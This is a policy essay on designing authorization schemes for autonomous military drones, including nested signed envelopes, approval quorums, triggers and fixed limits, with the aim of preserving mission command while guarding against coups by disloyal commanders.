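The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it in 2017 and 2023. Deveraux (2026) explains in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a U.S. Army War College monograph, that a weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with its commander's intentions. If it cannot, it may not change its mission or carry on under a broader intent. It must get further guidance from a human operator, and if it can't reach one, it must destroy itself or return to base.

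On this reading, American policy already contains a kind of mission checkpoint, since autonomous drones at Harn could not move to the ford on their own. Deveraux notes that the rule burdens units with poor communications. It has probably hindered commanders little so far. In NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, a Pentagon official said the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

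The directive's checkpoint needs only one operator, who could be working for a disloyal general. But several undersecretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a lethal autonomous weapon before anyone can develop it. Deveraux complains that the directive gives far less guidance on using the weapon afterwards. The word "appropriate", which qualifies the directive's rule on human judgment, appears nearly two dozen times in the short document.

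American officials have also accepted the idea of an envelope. In a 2018 working paper for talks at the United Nations, they described an autonomous system that could operate only inside set boundaries, such as an enemy headquarters complex. In 2023 the group of government experts at those talks recommended that states limit such weapons' targets and the duration, area and scale of their operations. The recommendation is not binding, but it covers nearly the same fields as the order for Harn.

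The directive may soon change, if it has not already. In June, President Trump set a 90-day deadline for updating it in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). That deadline passed in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version. The memorandum also requires a review every year. The update must promote AI systems "that respect the chain of command and operational authorities", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an Associated Press story.

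Signed orders could help preserve the chain of command, because a drone that checks its commander's signature is harder to hijack than one that obeys anyone with a radio and a stolen password. The Pentagon might therefore welcome them as a way to keep enemies out, even if it rejected a rule that several people must sign, which would also restrain the commander.

The Pentagon is preparing to loosen its approval requirements for attacks. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV describes a revision of American targeting doctrine that the military approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The new text describes an expected shift from humans initiating actions to AI initiating them while a human monitors. It says the speed of future war and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems", but it also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight.

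If operators stop approving attacks, approval of the mission becomes the last point at which a person decides. Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary whom Deveraux quotes, thinks this can be enough, because a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack satisfies the standard of appropriate judgment even if the weapon then acts alone. That makes the mission decision far more important, but Work does not ask for more than one person to make it.

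### Pressure for faster approval

Deveraux wants commanders to plan autonomous missions with a checklist covering flight paths, engagement areas, targets and how long the weapon may operate without human contact. A completed checklist would set most of the limits in an envelope. But he argues that reserving launch authority for the defence secretary or a theatre commander would "turn a tactical tool into a strategic weapon". He would have a division or joint task force authorize the most controversial missions, those deep in enemy territory, and let a brigade or even a battalion authorize others.

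Existing practice supports him, since the Army already sets different release levels for long-range missiles and remotely scattered mines. His proposal shows that an officer can accept tight limits on machines and still resist sending the decision up the chain of command. But it would do little to prevent a coup, because a division commander with authority to release his own drones needs nobody else's consent, and a division is large enough to seize a capital.

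In July 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth also delegated some decisions about drones, letting colonels and Navy captains buy and test small ones without going through the central purchasing offices. The change does not conflict directly with a checkpoint, because it covers buying drones and not launching them on autonomous missions, but it would make a checkpoint harder to install. If hundreds of units choose their own drones, somebody has to make sure that every model checks signatures, and a unit could buy a commercial drone that does not.

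In a September 2026 memo on defences against drones, Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force. If an official has not answered after 30 days, the applicant must notify the secretary's office. Hegseth reissued the memo in November, and officials now have to record a delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

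The memo deals with getting equipment to troops and leaves the rules on operational use unchanged. Its deadlines are days and weeks, while a battalion commander at a river may have only minutes. It is still a useful sign of attitudes, because it puts the burden of justification on the person who refuses. A key holder under the same rule would have to justify refusals in writing but not approvals, and would soon learn that approving was less trouble. An army that wanted honest refusals would need to require reasons for both approvals and refusals, or for neither.

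### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. According to C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026), its purpose is to fix a purchasing system that cannot keep pace with technology. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will set up its own component of the command. A Pentagon memo of 30 November requires a commander to be nominated by 7 January 2027 and the command to begin operating on 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026) quotes the command's approved mission in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The mission covers building cheap unmanned systems in large numbers and using them to deliver "persistent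 combat power", but it does not mention who approves the systems' missions.

Such a command could make a checkpoint easier to build. Williams (2026) reported in July, in *Under new management*, that Hegseth had already ordered a single manager for unmanned systems who reports directly to him. An office that coordinates investment across the services could require every new drone to check signatures the same way. But the services will keep most of the money and the purchasing, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, so the office would still need their cooperation.

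By putting many machines under one general, the command could also increase the danger that checkpoints address. How many it would control in a war is unclear, because the plans deal mainly with money, staff and equipment. They give the Army until the 2028 financial year to speed up fielding autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and reconnaissance systems. Designing a signature check into those machines now would be much cheaper than adding one later, but officials in a hurry have little reason to accept another requirement.

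### What surveys of troops suggest

Surveys offer some evidence that troops would accept limits on machines. Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow found that American military cadets were more willing to deploy in teams where humans directed the robots than in teams where the machine gave directions. *Meaningful Human Command* reports this preference but not the number of cadets or the size of the gap. Cadets have also not yet commanded anyone in battle, so their answers are better evidence of what future officers believe than of how they will act under pressure.

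Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed people with more direct experience, the American controllers and observers who guide air strikes and artillery fire. These respondents saw drones as riskier and less trustworthy than crewed aircraft. The researchers concluded that troops in direct contact with the enemy would be reluctant to delegate decisions to machines. Michael, who cites the survey, calls it limited. Human pilots also flew the drones these troops knew, from a safe distance, so part of the distrust may have been of those pilots rather than of software.

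In that survey, respondents with more experience of drones were more likely to prefer them. If familiarity has the same effect with autonomous weapons, officers may accept strict limits such as checkpoints at first, then press to remove them once the machines have worked well for a year. An army that wanted lasting limits would do better to adopt them early.

Both surveys concern trust in machines, but a checkpoint against coups also implies distrust of commanders. An officer might support barring a drone from changing its own mission but resent needing a judge's signature to launch it. Researchers would have to ask about this directly, for example by varying whether a brigade commander, a panel of generals or a panel that includes a judge must approve the same mission.

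### Checks held outside the chain of command

The clearest recent conflict over an outside check concerns Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic wanted its contract to guarantee that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or to watch Americans. Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. Broadband Breakfast reports that Trump tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude and that Hegseth sought to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation meant to guard against foreign sabotage. Anthropic sued. By early October 2026, a federal appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company, according to a C4ISRNET headline.

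The June memorandum turned the government's position into a rule. Contracts must prevent suppliers from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026). The White House's answer to misuse at home is to make commanders at every level personally accountable for keeping AI from censoring speech or conducting unauthorized surveillance, with lines of accountability that its *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes as running "under the Constitutional chain of command". This deters officers who expect to face an inquiry afterwards, but not those who expect to be in power.

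The dispute is strong evidence that the present leadership will not let a private company limit military operations. It is weaker evidence that the leadership would reject limits imposed by courts or legislatures. The Pentagon can argue that voters never chose Anthropic and that a supplier should not be able to switch off weapons during a war. Neither argument applies to a judge or legislator who holds a key under a law Congress has passed. Even the remote off-switch that Davidson and colleagues want would be compatible with the memorandum if federal officials held it, but not if the manufacturer did.

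An official outside the chain of command would face a different objection, that the Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief. But the Constitution also gives Congress power to make rules for the armed forces, so both sides would have legal arguments, and the dispute would probably reach the courts. A law that applied only to autonomous missions inside the United States would be easier to defend than one that let a judge delay a battle abroad.

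Section 917 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for the 2027 financial year, which Congress was considering in 2026, would authorize a robotic and autonomous systems command with its own budget, career fields and authority to run tests. According to the National Law Review, the section largely mirrors Hegseth's plan but with more limited purchasing powers, and it was only in the Senate's version. The article does not mention any requirement for mission approval. The president can create the command without new legislation, but the Senate must confirm its commander, and some of the purchasing powers may require a new law. Under the Pentagon's November memo, the secretary could delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act.

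Congress could use the bill or the confirmation hearing to ask who will be able to launch the command's machines. Senators have more leverage now than they will once the command is running. The policy group ARI likewise argued in an April 2026 paper that limits on AI weapons generally are much easier to impose before the weapons reach the troops, because programmes gain supporters and units come to depend on the equipment.

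ARI proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal attack, with exemptions for urgent defences such as shooting down missiles and a waiver for operational commanders. It also wants suppliers to document their systems' known failures before the Pentagon awards a contract. The five-second rule might prevent an attack on a bus that software mistook for a troop carrier, although an operator who took five seconds per target would approve 720 an hour. The rule would not stop a coup, since a disloyal commander could waive it.

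### Other armed forces

Australian military doctrine describes initiative as a duty and treats the commander's intent as essential to mission command. *Meaningful Human Command* compares the mission command principles of NATO and five Western armies, and only the Australian list includes verification. An army that already tells its officers to verify might object less to a signature check, as long as it applied to machines. But commanders verify their subordinates' work on their own authority, and a signature check would let a key holder check on the commanders themselves.

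The British Army may find a panel of approvers harder to accept. Its list in the same comparison includes unity of command and freedom of action, and the panel's veto would restrict both. The Royal Navy took a similar attitude to nuclear codes in the 1960s. These lists are only a rough guide to behaviour, since Western armies that share the doctrine apply it very differently.

China's People's Liberation Army answers to the Communist Party. Its units already share authority between a commander and a political commissar, who represents the party, and party committees make the major decisions. A rule that several people must approve a mission would be familiar to Chinese officers, and party leaders who worry about disloyal generals would have a strong reason to want it. The approvers would almost certainly be party members whom the leadership could replace, so the system could stop a mutiny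 but not restrain the party's leader.

China has also supported an international ban on autonomous weapons, but one that would prohibit very little. Its 2018 position covered only weapons with a set of extreme features, including being impossible to stop once started. *Meaningful Human Command* calls the criteria implausible. A Chinese drone force that could be switched off would fall outside the ban, regardless of who had the authority to do it.

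In 2024, Russia's delegation told the UN talks that terms such as "meaningful human control" have no general relation to law and only politicize the discussion. A government that will not discuss the degree of human involvement with other states is unlikely to let them inspect its approval system. This makes checkpoints harder to accept elsewhere, because an American officer can ask why his drones should wait for three signatures when an enemy's might need one. A domestic checkpoint does not depend on other countries adopting one, because it guards against a coup from inside the country, but the officer's argument will carry weight with legislators whenever a war seems close.

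## Can subordinates keep their initiative under central authorization?

An officer whose drones need three signatures will resent the rule most when he has to request them in the middle of a fight. Several designs try to avoid such requests. Headquarters can approve broad limits and let each commander set narrower ones for the next level down. It can require signatures only for a short list of dangerous missions. It can let the local commander decide how freely the machines may fire, or it can build limits into the machines and leave officers their usual latitude. Armies have used parts of these designs for decades, but mainly to prevent accidents rather than coups.

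### Handing down a smaller envelope

In computer security, attenuation lets each holder of a permission narrow it for the next holder but never widen it. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) presents a credential that works this way for online services that share access to files.

The service that keeps the files hashes a secret key together with a random number and gives out the result as a seal. A holder can pass on less access than she received without contacting the service. She writes a condition, such as "read only", and hashes it with her seal to make a new one. She passes on the conditions and the new seal but keeps the old one. The next holder can add conditions in the same way but can't remove hers, because nobody can work back from the new seal to the old. To check a permission, the service repeats the calculation from its secret key and tests every condition.

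Drones could not safely use this version, because every drone would need the secret key to check a seal. MAVLink's shared secret has the same weakness. Birgisson and colleagues also describe a slower version that avoids the problem by using public keys.

Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, applies the idea to AI agents that pass parts of a task to other agents. Each holder signs the next permission with a private key and links it to the one before. The new permission can't be broader than the last, and its lifetime and the number of further handovers are limited. Anyone with the original issuer's public key can check the whole chain offline. The final holder must also prove possession of a private key, so a thief who copies the chain can't use it. The document is a working draft that expires in December 2026, and it covers software tools,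 not weapons. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that early proposals agree on narrowing permissions at every step, but describes this as an intuition shared by a few sources, not a consensus.

### From corps to company

Suppose three of five key holders sign an order for a corps, a force of several divisions, on the River Sorn. Each commander then signs a smaller envelope for one of the units under them. Positions are measured along the river from the corps's boundary, and every area extends the same distance on both banks.

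| Level | Stretch of river | Distance from each bank | Area | Hours | Drones | Handovers left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corps | km 0–60 | 20 km | 2,400 km² | 72, Monday to Wednesday | 2,000 | 4 |
| Division | km 10–40 | 15 km | 900 km² | 48, Tuesday and Wednesday | 800 | 3 |
| Brigade | km 20–35 | 6 km | 180 km² | 24, Wednesday | 200 | 2 |
| Battalion | km 24–32 | 2.5 km | 40 km² | 12, Wednesday 0400 to 1600 | 60 | 1 |
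| Company | km 26–30 | 1.5 km | 12 km² | 6, Wednesday 0400 to 1000 | 15 | 0 |

Before launch, a technician loads all five orders onto each of the company's drones. The drone checks the key holders' signatures on the top order and the commander's signature on each order below it. It also confirms that each lower order stays within the limits of the one above.

The bridge at km 27 has been destroyed, and scouts find a ford at km 31. The ford is outside the company's stretch but inside the battalion's, so the battalion commander signs a new order for km 28 to 32 and the drones set out. He has not called brigade, and the key holders have not acted since Monday.

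If the only ford is at km 34, the battalion commander might sign an order for km 30 to 34, believing that brigade would agree. The drones would compare 34 with the battalion's limit of 32 and refuse. They would also refuse an order that exceeded the battalion's other limits, such as one for 80 drones or one that ran until 1800.

The signing device could catch the mistake earlier. *DelegateGuard* (2026), a design for AI agents, gives the example of an agent that tries to let a worker send data to an outside address that the agent's own permission does not cover. The system rejects the handover before the worker starts. Macaroons would instead add the new condition to the old ones and require all of them to hold, so the drones would fly to km 30 to 32 and stop short of the ford. That may be worse than staying on the ground.

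An invented example illustrates how much initiative this saves. Suppose that of every 100 changes of plan, 60 fit the company's envelope, 25 need the battalion's, 10 the brigade's, 4 the division's and 1 the corps's. Suppose also that each radio link up the chain works 80% of the time. About 11 changes then stall because the company can't reach the right commander. If all 40 changes outside the company's envelope had to go up five links to the key holders, about 27 would stall.

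### Totals, purposes and cancellations

Even if each order must be narrower than the one that authorizes it, the orders together can exceed the commander's limit. A battalion commander with 60 drones could sign one order giving 40 to A Company and another giving 40 to B Company. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a design for networks of AI agents, therefore requires that the sum of what a holder gives out at once never exceed what the holder has left. Listing drones by serial number largely prevents commanders from giving out too many, since no order can add a sixty-first drone, but it does not help with an allowance that several units share.

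Suppose the battalion is authorized to destroy two railway bridges, and its commander allots one strike each to A Company and B Company. B Company uses its strike. A Company orders its strike too, but jamming blocks the report, so the commander assumes that the drone crashed and reassigns A Company's strike to B Company, which uses it. Then A Company's drone arrives and destroys a third bridge.

*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes the same sequence with payments by AI agents. Its remedy is to count an uncertain action as used until someone proves that it did not happen, however long that takes. The paper also shows that a unit cut off from the others can safely use only what its superior allotted to it alone beforehand. A company that has run out of strikes could not borrow one from a neighbour it cannot reach, even if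 the neighbour does not need it.

Neighbouring commanders can't easily lend ground either. In the earlier example, the battalion commander across the railway could not authorize the drones to use the ford, because his order covers that ground but not the drones, whose own order doesn't extend there. Brigade has authority over both and could approve the crossing if it were in contact. Zhu and Wang warn that a worker with two superiors doesn't have their combined authority, so an army would need a special rule for such loans.

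Purposes are harder to nest than places, hours and numbers. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) notes that narrowing permissions requires an agreed ordering of them, which depends on the field, and that limiting what an agent can access is easier than limiting what it does. DelegateGuard arranges purposes as labels, so that formatting a summary counts as part of summarizing. An army could place "destroy armour at the crossing" under "defend the river line", but somebody would have to decide whether "clear civilians from the bridge" belongs there too. *CAPMAS* (2026) argues that no finite list of permissions can capture everything people ask for in ordinary language.

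Somebody also has to choose the limits at every level. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that cryptography can stop a handover from widening a permission, but the choice of what to permit may depend on a model. A hurried staff that let software draft 50 narrower orders could sign orders that all stay within the original order's limits but still permit far too much.

Nested envelopes make it less urgent to cancel an order, because the company's permission ends after six hours even if no message gets through, while the corps's lasts three days. An army should still check for other authorizations that could keep drones flying. One system in the *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* survey lets an agent keep its access while any independent authorization remains valid. Under that rule, drones that one division had lent to another might keep flying on one division's order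 after the other had cancelled its own.

### A disloyal general with a valid envelope

Attenuation restricts a company commander far more than a corps commander. The corps commander's limits, measured as area times hours times drones, are 320,000 times as large. If the capital lies at km 50, the corps commander can send drones there, but the company, battalion, brigade and division commanders in the table can't.

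Niyikiza's scheme lets a commander hand over authority equal to his own, so a commander with 2,000 drones could give them all to one accomplice. DelegateGuard requires each handover to reduce the number of further handovers allowed, but that would not limit how many drones he could hand over. If a rule barred commanders from passing more than half their drones to one subordinate, he would only need two accomplices instead of one.

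A better remedy is a condition that no one below the key holders can remove. Macaroons can require fresh proof from an outside party before a particular use. The corps order could allow drones to enter km 45 to 55 only with a new approval from a panel that includes a judge, and every order below would inherit that condition. If plotters jammed the capital, the approval could not arrive and the drones would stay out. Jamming would therefore help the government here, although jamming a checkpoint at the front helps the enemy. However, the condition would cover only the area it names, so the general could still use his drones elsewhere to block the roads that loyal troops need.

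### Signatures for a few dangerous missions

An army could instead let commanders launch most autonomous missions alone and require a quorum only for a few triggers. The U.S. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence proposed something similar for a different purpose in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*. Where feasible and necessary, it wanted weapons to stop at certain points until a person had reviewed their status and authorized the next actions. A weapon in a city would need to stop more often than one under water, where little changes and few civilians are present. The commission called explicit approval of every step "neither realistic nor desirable", partly because commanders might use cruder unguided weapons instead.

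The commission wanted people to remain accountable for attacks, and a single operator would satisfy its rule, whether loyal or not. To guard against a coup, central authorization would need triggers that plotters can't avoid. Three candidates are use on home territory, more than a set number of machines under one commander, and a change of objective.

A rule requiring central authorization on home territory needs an exemption for exercises, because drones spend most of their time there, in factories, barracks and training areas. A coup plotter would call his operation an exercise. The army could limit exercises to mapped ranges and ban live munitions, so that his drones would be unarmed and couldn't leave the range unless someone deceived their navigation. An invasion is harder to handle, because every mission would then need central authorization and commanders would ask the government to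 suspend the rule. The government would be less likely to suspend a permanent zone around the capital than a rule covering the whole country, but a plotter could then post his drones one kilometre outside the zone, on the roads into the city.

**Number of machines.** Suppose the limit is 100 drones per commander, and a general has ten subordinates with 99 each. Everyone is within the limit, but the general commands 990 drones if all ten obey him. Counting every machine below a commander would close this gap, but then every general would always exceed the limit. How well the limit works depends on how many drones a coup needs. Suppose each subordinate would join the general with a probability of 0.3, independently. If 99 drones are enough, he finds at least one accomplice 97% of the time. If he needs 550, he finds the required six accomplices about 5% of the time. Nobody knows how many drones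 a coup would need, and a general who has picked his own subordinates will have better odds than these.

A plotter can avoid the change-of-objective trigger by starting with an objective that he will never have to change. "Hold the crossings of the Sorn," for example, covers both Harn and the bridges in the capital. He could also request a series of small changes, unless the system added them up. Davidson and colleagues wanted more approvers for larger changes of strategic objective, but a drone cannot measure how strategic a change is.

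A force can also stay just below all three triggers, for example by parking 99 drones outside the zone under last month's objective. Software could look for suspicious combinations. *AgentCap* (2026), a design for AI agents, includes permissions that can list combinations of actions to deny, and the *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* survey describes a system that uses an agent's history for the same purpose. These checks work only if all requests pass through one place.

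Burak Oktenli argues in Global Security Review's *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* (2026) that foreign adversaries can exploit triggers too, by learning when allied machines will respond and adjusting their provocations to fit. He wants allies to publish what triggers human review in their systems and to adopt a common procedure for halting each other's machines. Publication would help a coalition commander avoid surprises, and a domestic plotter would learn little from it that he could not read in his own army's regulations.

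The main attraction of this design is that most missions would not have to wait for approval. The few that did might wait less than expected. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes a method by which an AI agent sends a request to a person's device and keeps working until the answer comes. Drones with a 12-minute flight to a restricted area could set off at once and would wait at its edge only if three key holders took more than 12 minutes to reply. Without a communications link, they would turn back.

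### A posture that the local commander sets

The American Mind's opinion essay *Machines Under Command* proposes governing autonomous weapons with the weapons control statuses that air-defence crews already use. Under weapons hold, a unit fires only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under weapons tight, it fires only at targets positively identified as hostile. Under weapons free, it may fire at anything not positively identified as friendly.

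Weapons free can permit many more attacks than weapons tight. If drones detect 40 vehicles and identify 10 as enemy and 5 as friendly, they may attack 10 under weapons tight and 35 under weapons free. The essay proposes allowing looser settings for warships in the Taiwan Strait, where it describes targets as easy to tell apart, and requiring weapons hold in central Tehran, with a person authorizing each attack. The responsible commander would set the status, within limits that depend on how hard it is to distinguish targets in the area.

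A battalion commander at Harn could use this immediately, because he already knows the three statuses and would stay free to move the drones to either ford. Unlike purposes, the statuses run in order from strict to loose, so headquarters could approve the loosest status allowed in each area and let commanders tighten it without asking.

The design is a weak protection against coups, because a weapons control status governs when drones fire, not where they go or who commands them. Drones under weapons hold could seal off a parliament, and might fire "in self-defence" on loyal troops who tried to break through. Someone also has to load the list of friendly units, and a plotter who controlled that list could remove the loyal troops from it.

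The essay answers distrust of commanders by noting that the country already lets them set the same statuses for human crews. This is a good reply to the worry that officers will make mistakes but a poor one to the worry about coups, because human crews can hesitate or refuse, as several South Korean officers did in 2024.

### Deciding in advance

S. Kate Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes in *Meaningful Human Command* that commanders make their decisions before they send out autonomous systems. Her model is the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. In an advance control directive, a commander would specify the missions a system may carry out, its limits, the commander's goals and risk preferences, who is responsible for which functions, and what records the system must keep.

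The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers, simulation specialists and operational experts. They would slow down simulations of fast systems, such as cyber defences, and speed up slow ones, such as undersea patrols, until people could follow each decision. In the field, the machine would compare what it senses with the scenarios in the directive and choose among the authorized responses. When contact returned, it would report what it had done. The commander who signs the directive would need to know the system intimately, and the higher commander would need to understand the directive and accept ultimate responsibility.

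At Harn, the directive might tell the drones to use the ford at km 31 if the bridge is down, and to return if enemy armour already holds both crossings. The battalion commander would make on Tuesday the decisions that a human unit would make on Wednesday morning, so jamming would not matter. But he would have to anticipate the situations the drones could meet. Five yes-or-no conditions produce 32 situations, ten produce 1,024, and twenty produce more than a million. At a minute each, reviewing 1,024 would take 17 hours.

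Devitt acknowledges extensive evidence that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illness changes quickly and the conversations rarely go deep enough to cover what happens. She answers that machines, unlike patients, can have a limited set of functions and won't change their minds. The limited functions do make planning easier. But patients may change their minds for good reasons, such as a better prognosis, and a commander who learned something new could not tell a drone whose communications were jammed to abandon the earlier plan.

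Devitt's main concern is moral and legal responsibility. A directive signed by one commander would not stop that commander from using it in a coup. Key holders could also sign it, and they would have more time to read it than they would in battle. But they would still have to find the one harmful line among 1,024, perhaps a response to "unrest near the government quarter". If they missed it, the plotter could later trigger it with a false report, much as the Valkyrie conspirators did.

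### Limits on the machines alone

The remaining design requires no mission approval. Officers keep all the latitude that mission command gives them, and the machines have limits that no mission order can change, such as a ban on entering the capital, a maximum time in the air and a list of permitted target types.

Robert Work, the former deputy defence secretary, comes close to this in CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). In his scheme, the chain of command sets objectives, rules and limits, and a weapon may then find and attack targets by itself within fixed bounds of place and time. He would leave checks during an attack to the commander's discretion. His example is a munition that scatters 40 small weapons over a group of vehicles. The weapons strike within seconds, and checking each one would take 40 operators.

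His history shows that the U.S. military has been cautious about wide limits. CAPTOR, a mine that the Navy fielded in 1979, sat anchored in deep water, ignored surface ships and released a torpedo when it detected an enemy submarine. LOCAAS, a small flying weapon, could travel 70 miles and then search about 160 square kilometres for missile launchers, twice the area of the circle at Harn. It passed its tests, but leaders never fielded it because the risk of hitting the wrong target grew with the area and duration of the search. A data link would have let operators intervene, but it would have cost more and given an enemy something to attack. These leaders were cautious because they feared accidents, so their caution is weaker evidence that they would accept limits meant to guard against their own colleagues.

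Fixed limits would take away almost no initiative at Harn. The drones could take either ford immediately, as long as both lay within the area they may enter. But that area has to suit a whole war, so it would be very wide, and a colonel could misuse his drones anywhere inside it. If an invasion reached the capital, drones banned from entering it could not help defend it until someone lifted the ban.

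The power to lift the ban is therefore the most important part of the design. A president who controls the office that issues software updates could remove the ban from every drone in one night. If changes needed a quorum of independent key holders, the key holders might face ten requests a year instead of ten a day, and could spend a week on each. But they would have to review every update that could affect the limits, and frontline units may want new software every two weeks.

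### How the designs compare

A coup from above is carried out by the head of government or whoever appoints the approvers, and a coup from below by officers acting against the government. The entries for attenuation and triggers assume independent key holders.

| Design | Delay in battle | Breadth of the envelope | Coup from above | Coup from below | Likely acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attenuation | Short if the next commander up is in contact | Very wide at the top, narrow at the bottom | Stops one only if key holders refuse the top order | Strong against captains, weak against generals | Fairly good, since it follows the chain of command |
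| A few triggers | None for most missions, long for the rest without a link | Unlimited below the triggers | Good if the triggers cover the places a coup needs | Moderate, since plotters can stay just below | Good while triggers are rare, poor during an invasion |
| Local posture or advance directive | None, though a directive takes long preparation | Wide for movement, variable for firing | Almost none | Almost none unless others must also sign | High for statuses, uncertain for directives |
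| Limits on machines only | None inside the limits | As wide as the war requires | Good only if the leader can't change the limits | Good inside the banned places, weak elsewhere | High, since officers keep their latitude |

The designs work better together. Headquarters could sign nested envelopes with a ceiling on weapons status, require fresh approval near the capital, and fix a few limits in hardware. That would remove most of the calls from the front, but the main drawback would remain: an envelope wide enough to spare loyal officers a call also gives a disloyal one room to act.

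Key holders can choose where in the hierarchy to accept that drawback. The next table uses the envelopes from the corps example and allows each of three key holders ten minutes to read.

| Level at which key holders sign | Orders a day for 2,000 drones | Reading a day, in person-hours | Drones one disloyal commander controls at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corps | One every three days | 0.2 | 2,000 |
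| Division | 1.25 | 0.6 | 800 |
| Brigade | 10 | 5 | 200 |
| Battalion | 67 | 33 | 60 |
| Company | 533 | 267 | 15 |

For this force, the brigade looks like the best level for signing orders. Five person-hours a day is a light load for five people, and signing at battalion level would take almost seven times as much work. Signing at brigade level also restores some of the protection that human subordinates give. A corps commander who wanted all 2,000 drones would have to persuade ten colonels, each with a separate order, and some of them might ask what the mission was for. The drawback is that a brigade that needs to leave its 180 square kilometres has to reach the key holders, whereas under a corps order it could have asked the division.

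Even then, a colonel with 200 drones could do great harm if the capital lay in his stretch of river. That stretch needs stricter rules than the others, such as separate approval for every armed flight, or a garrison instead of drones.
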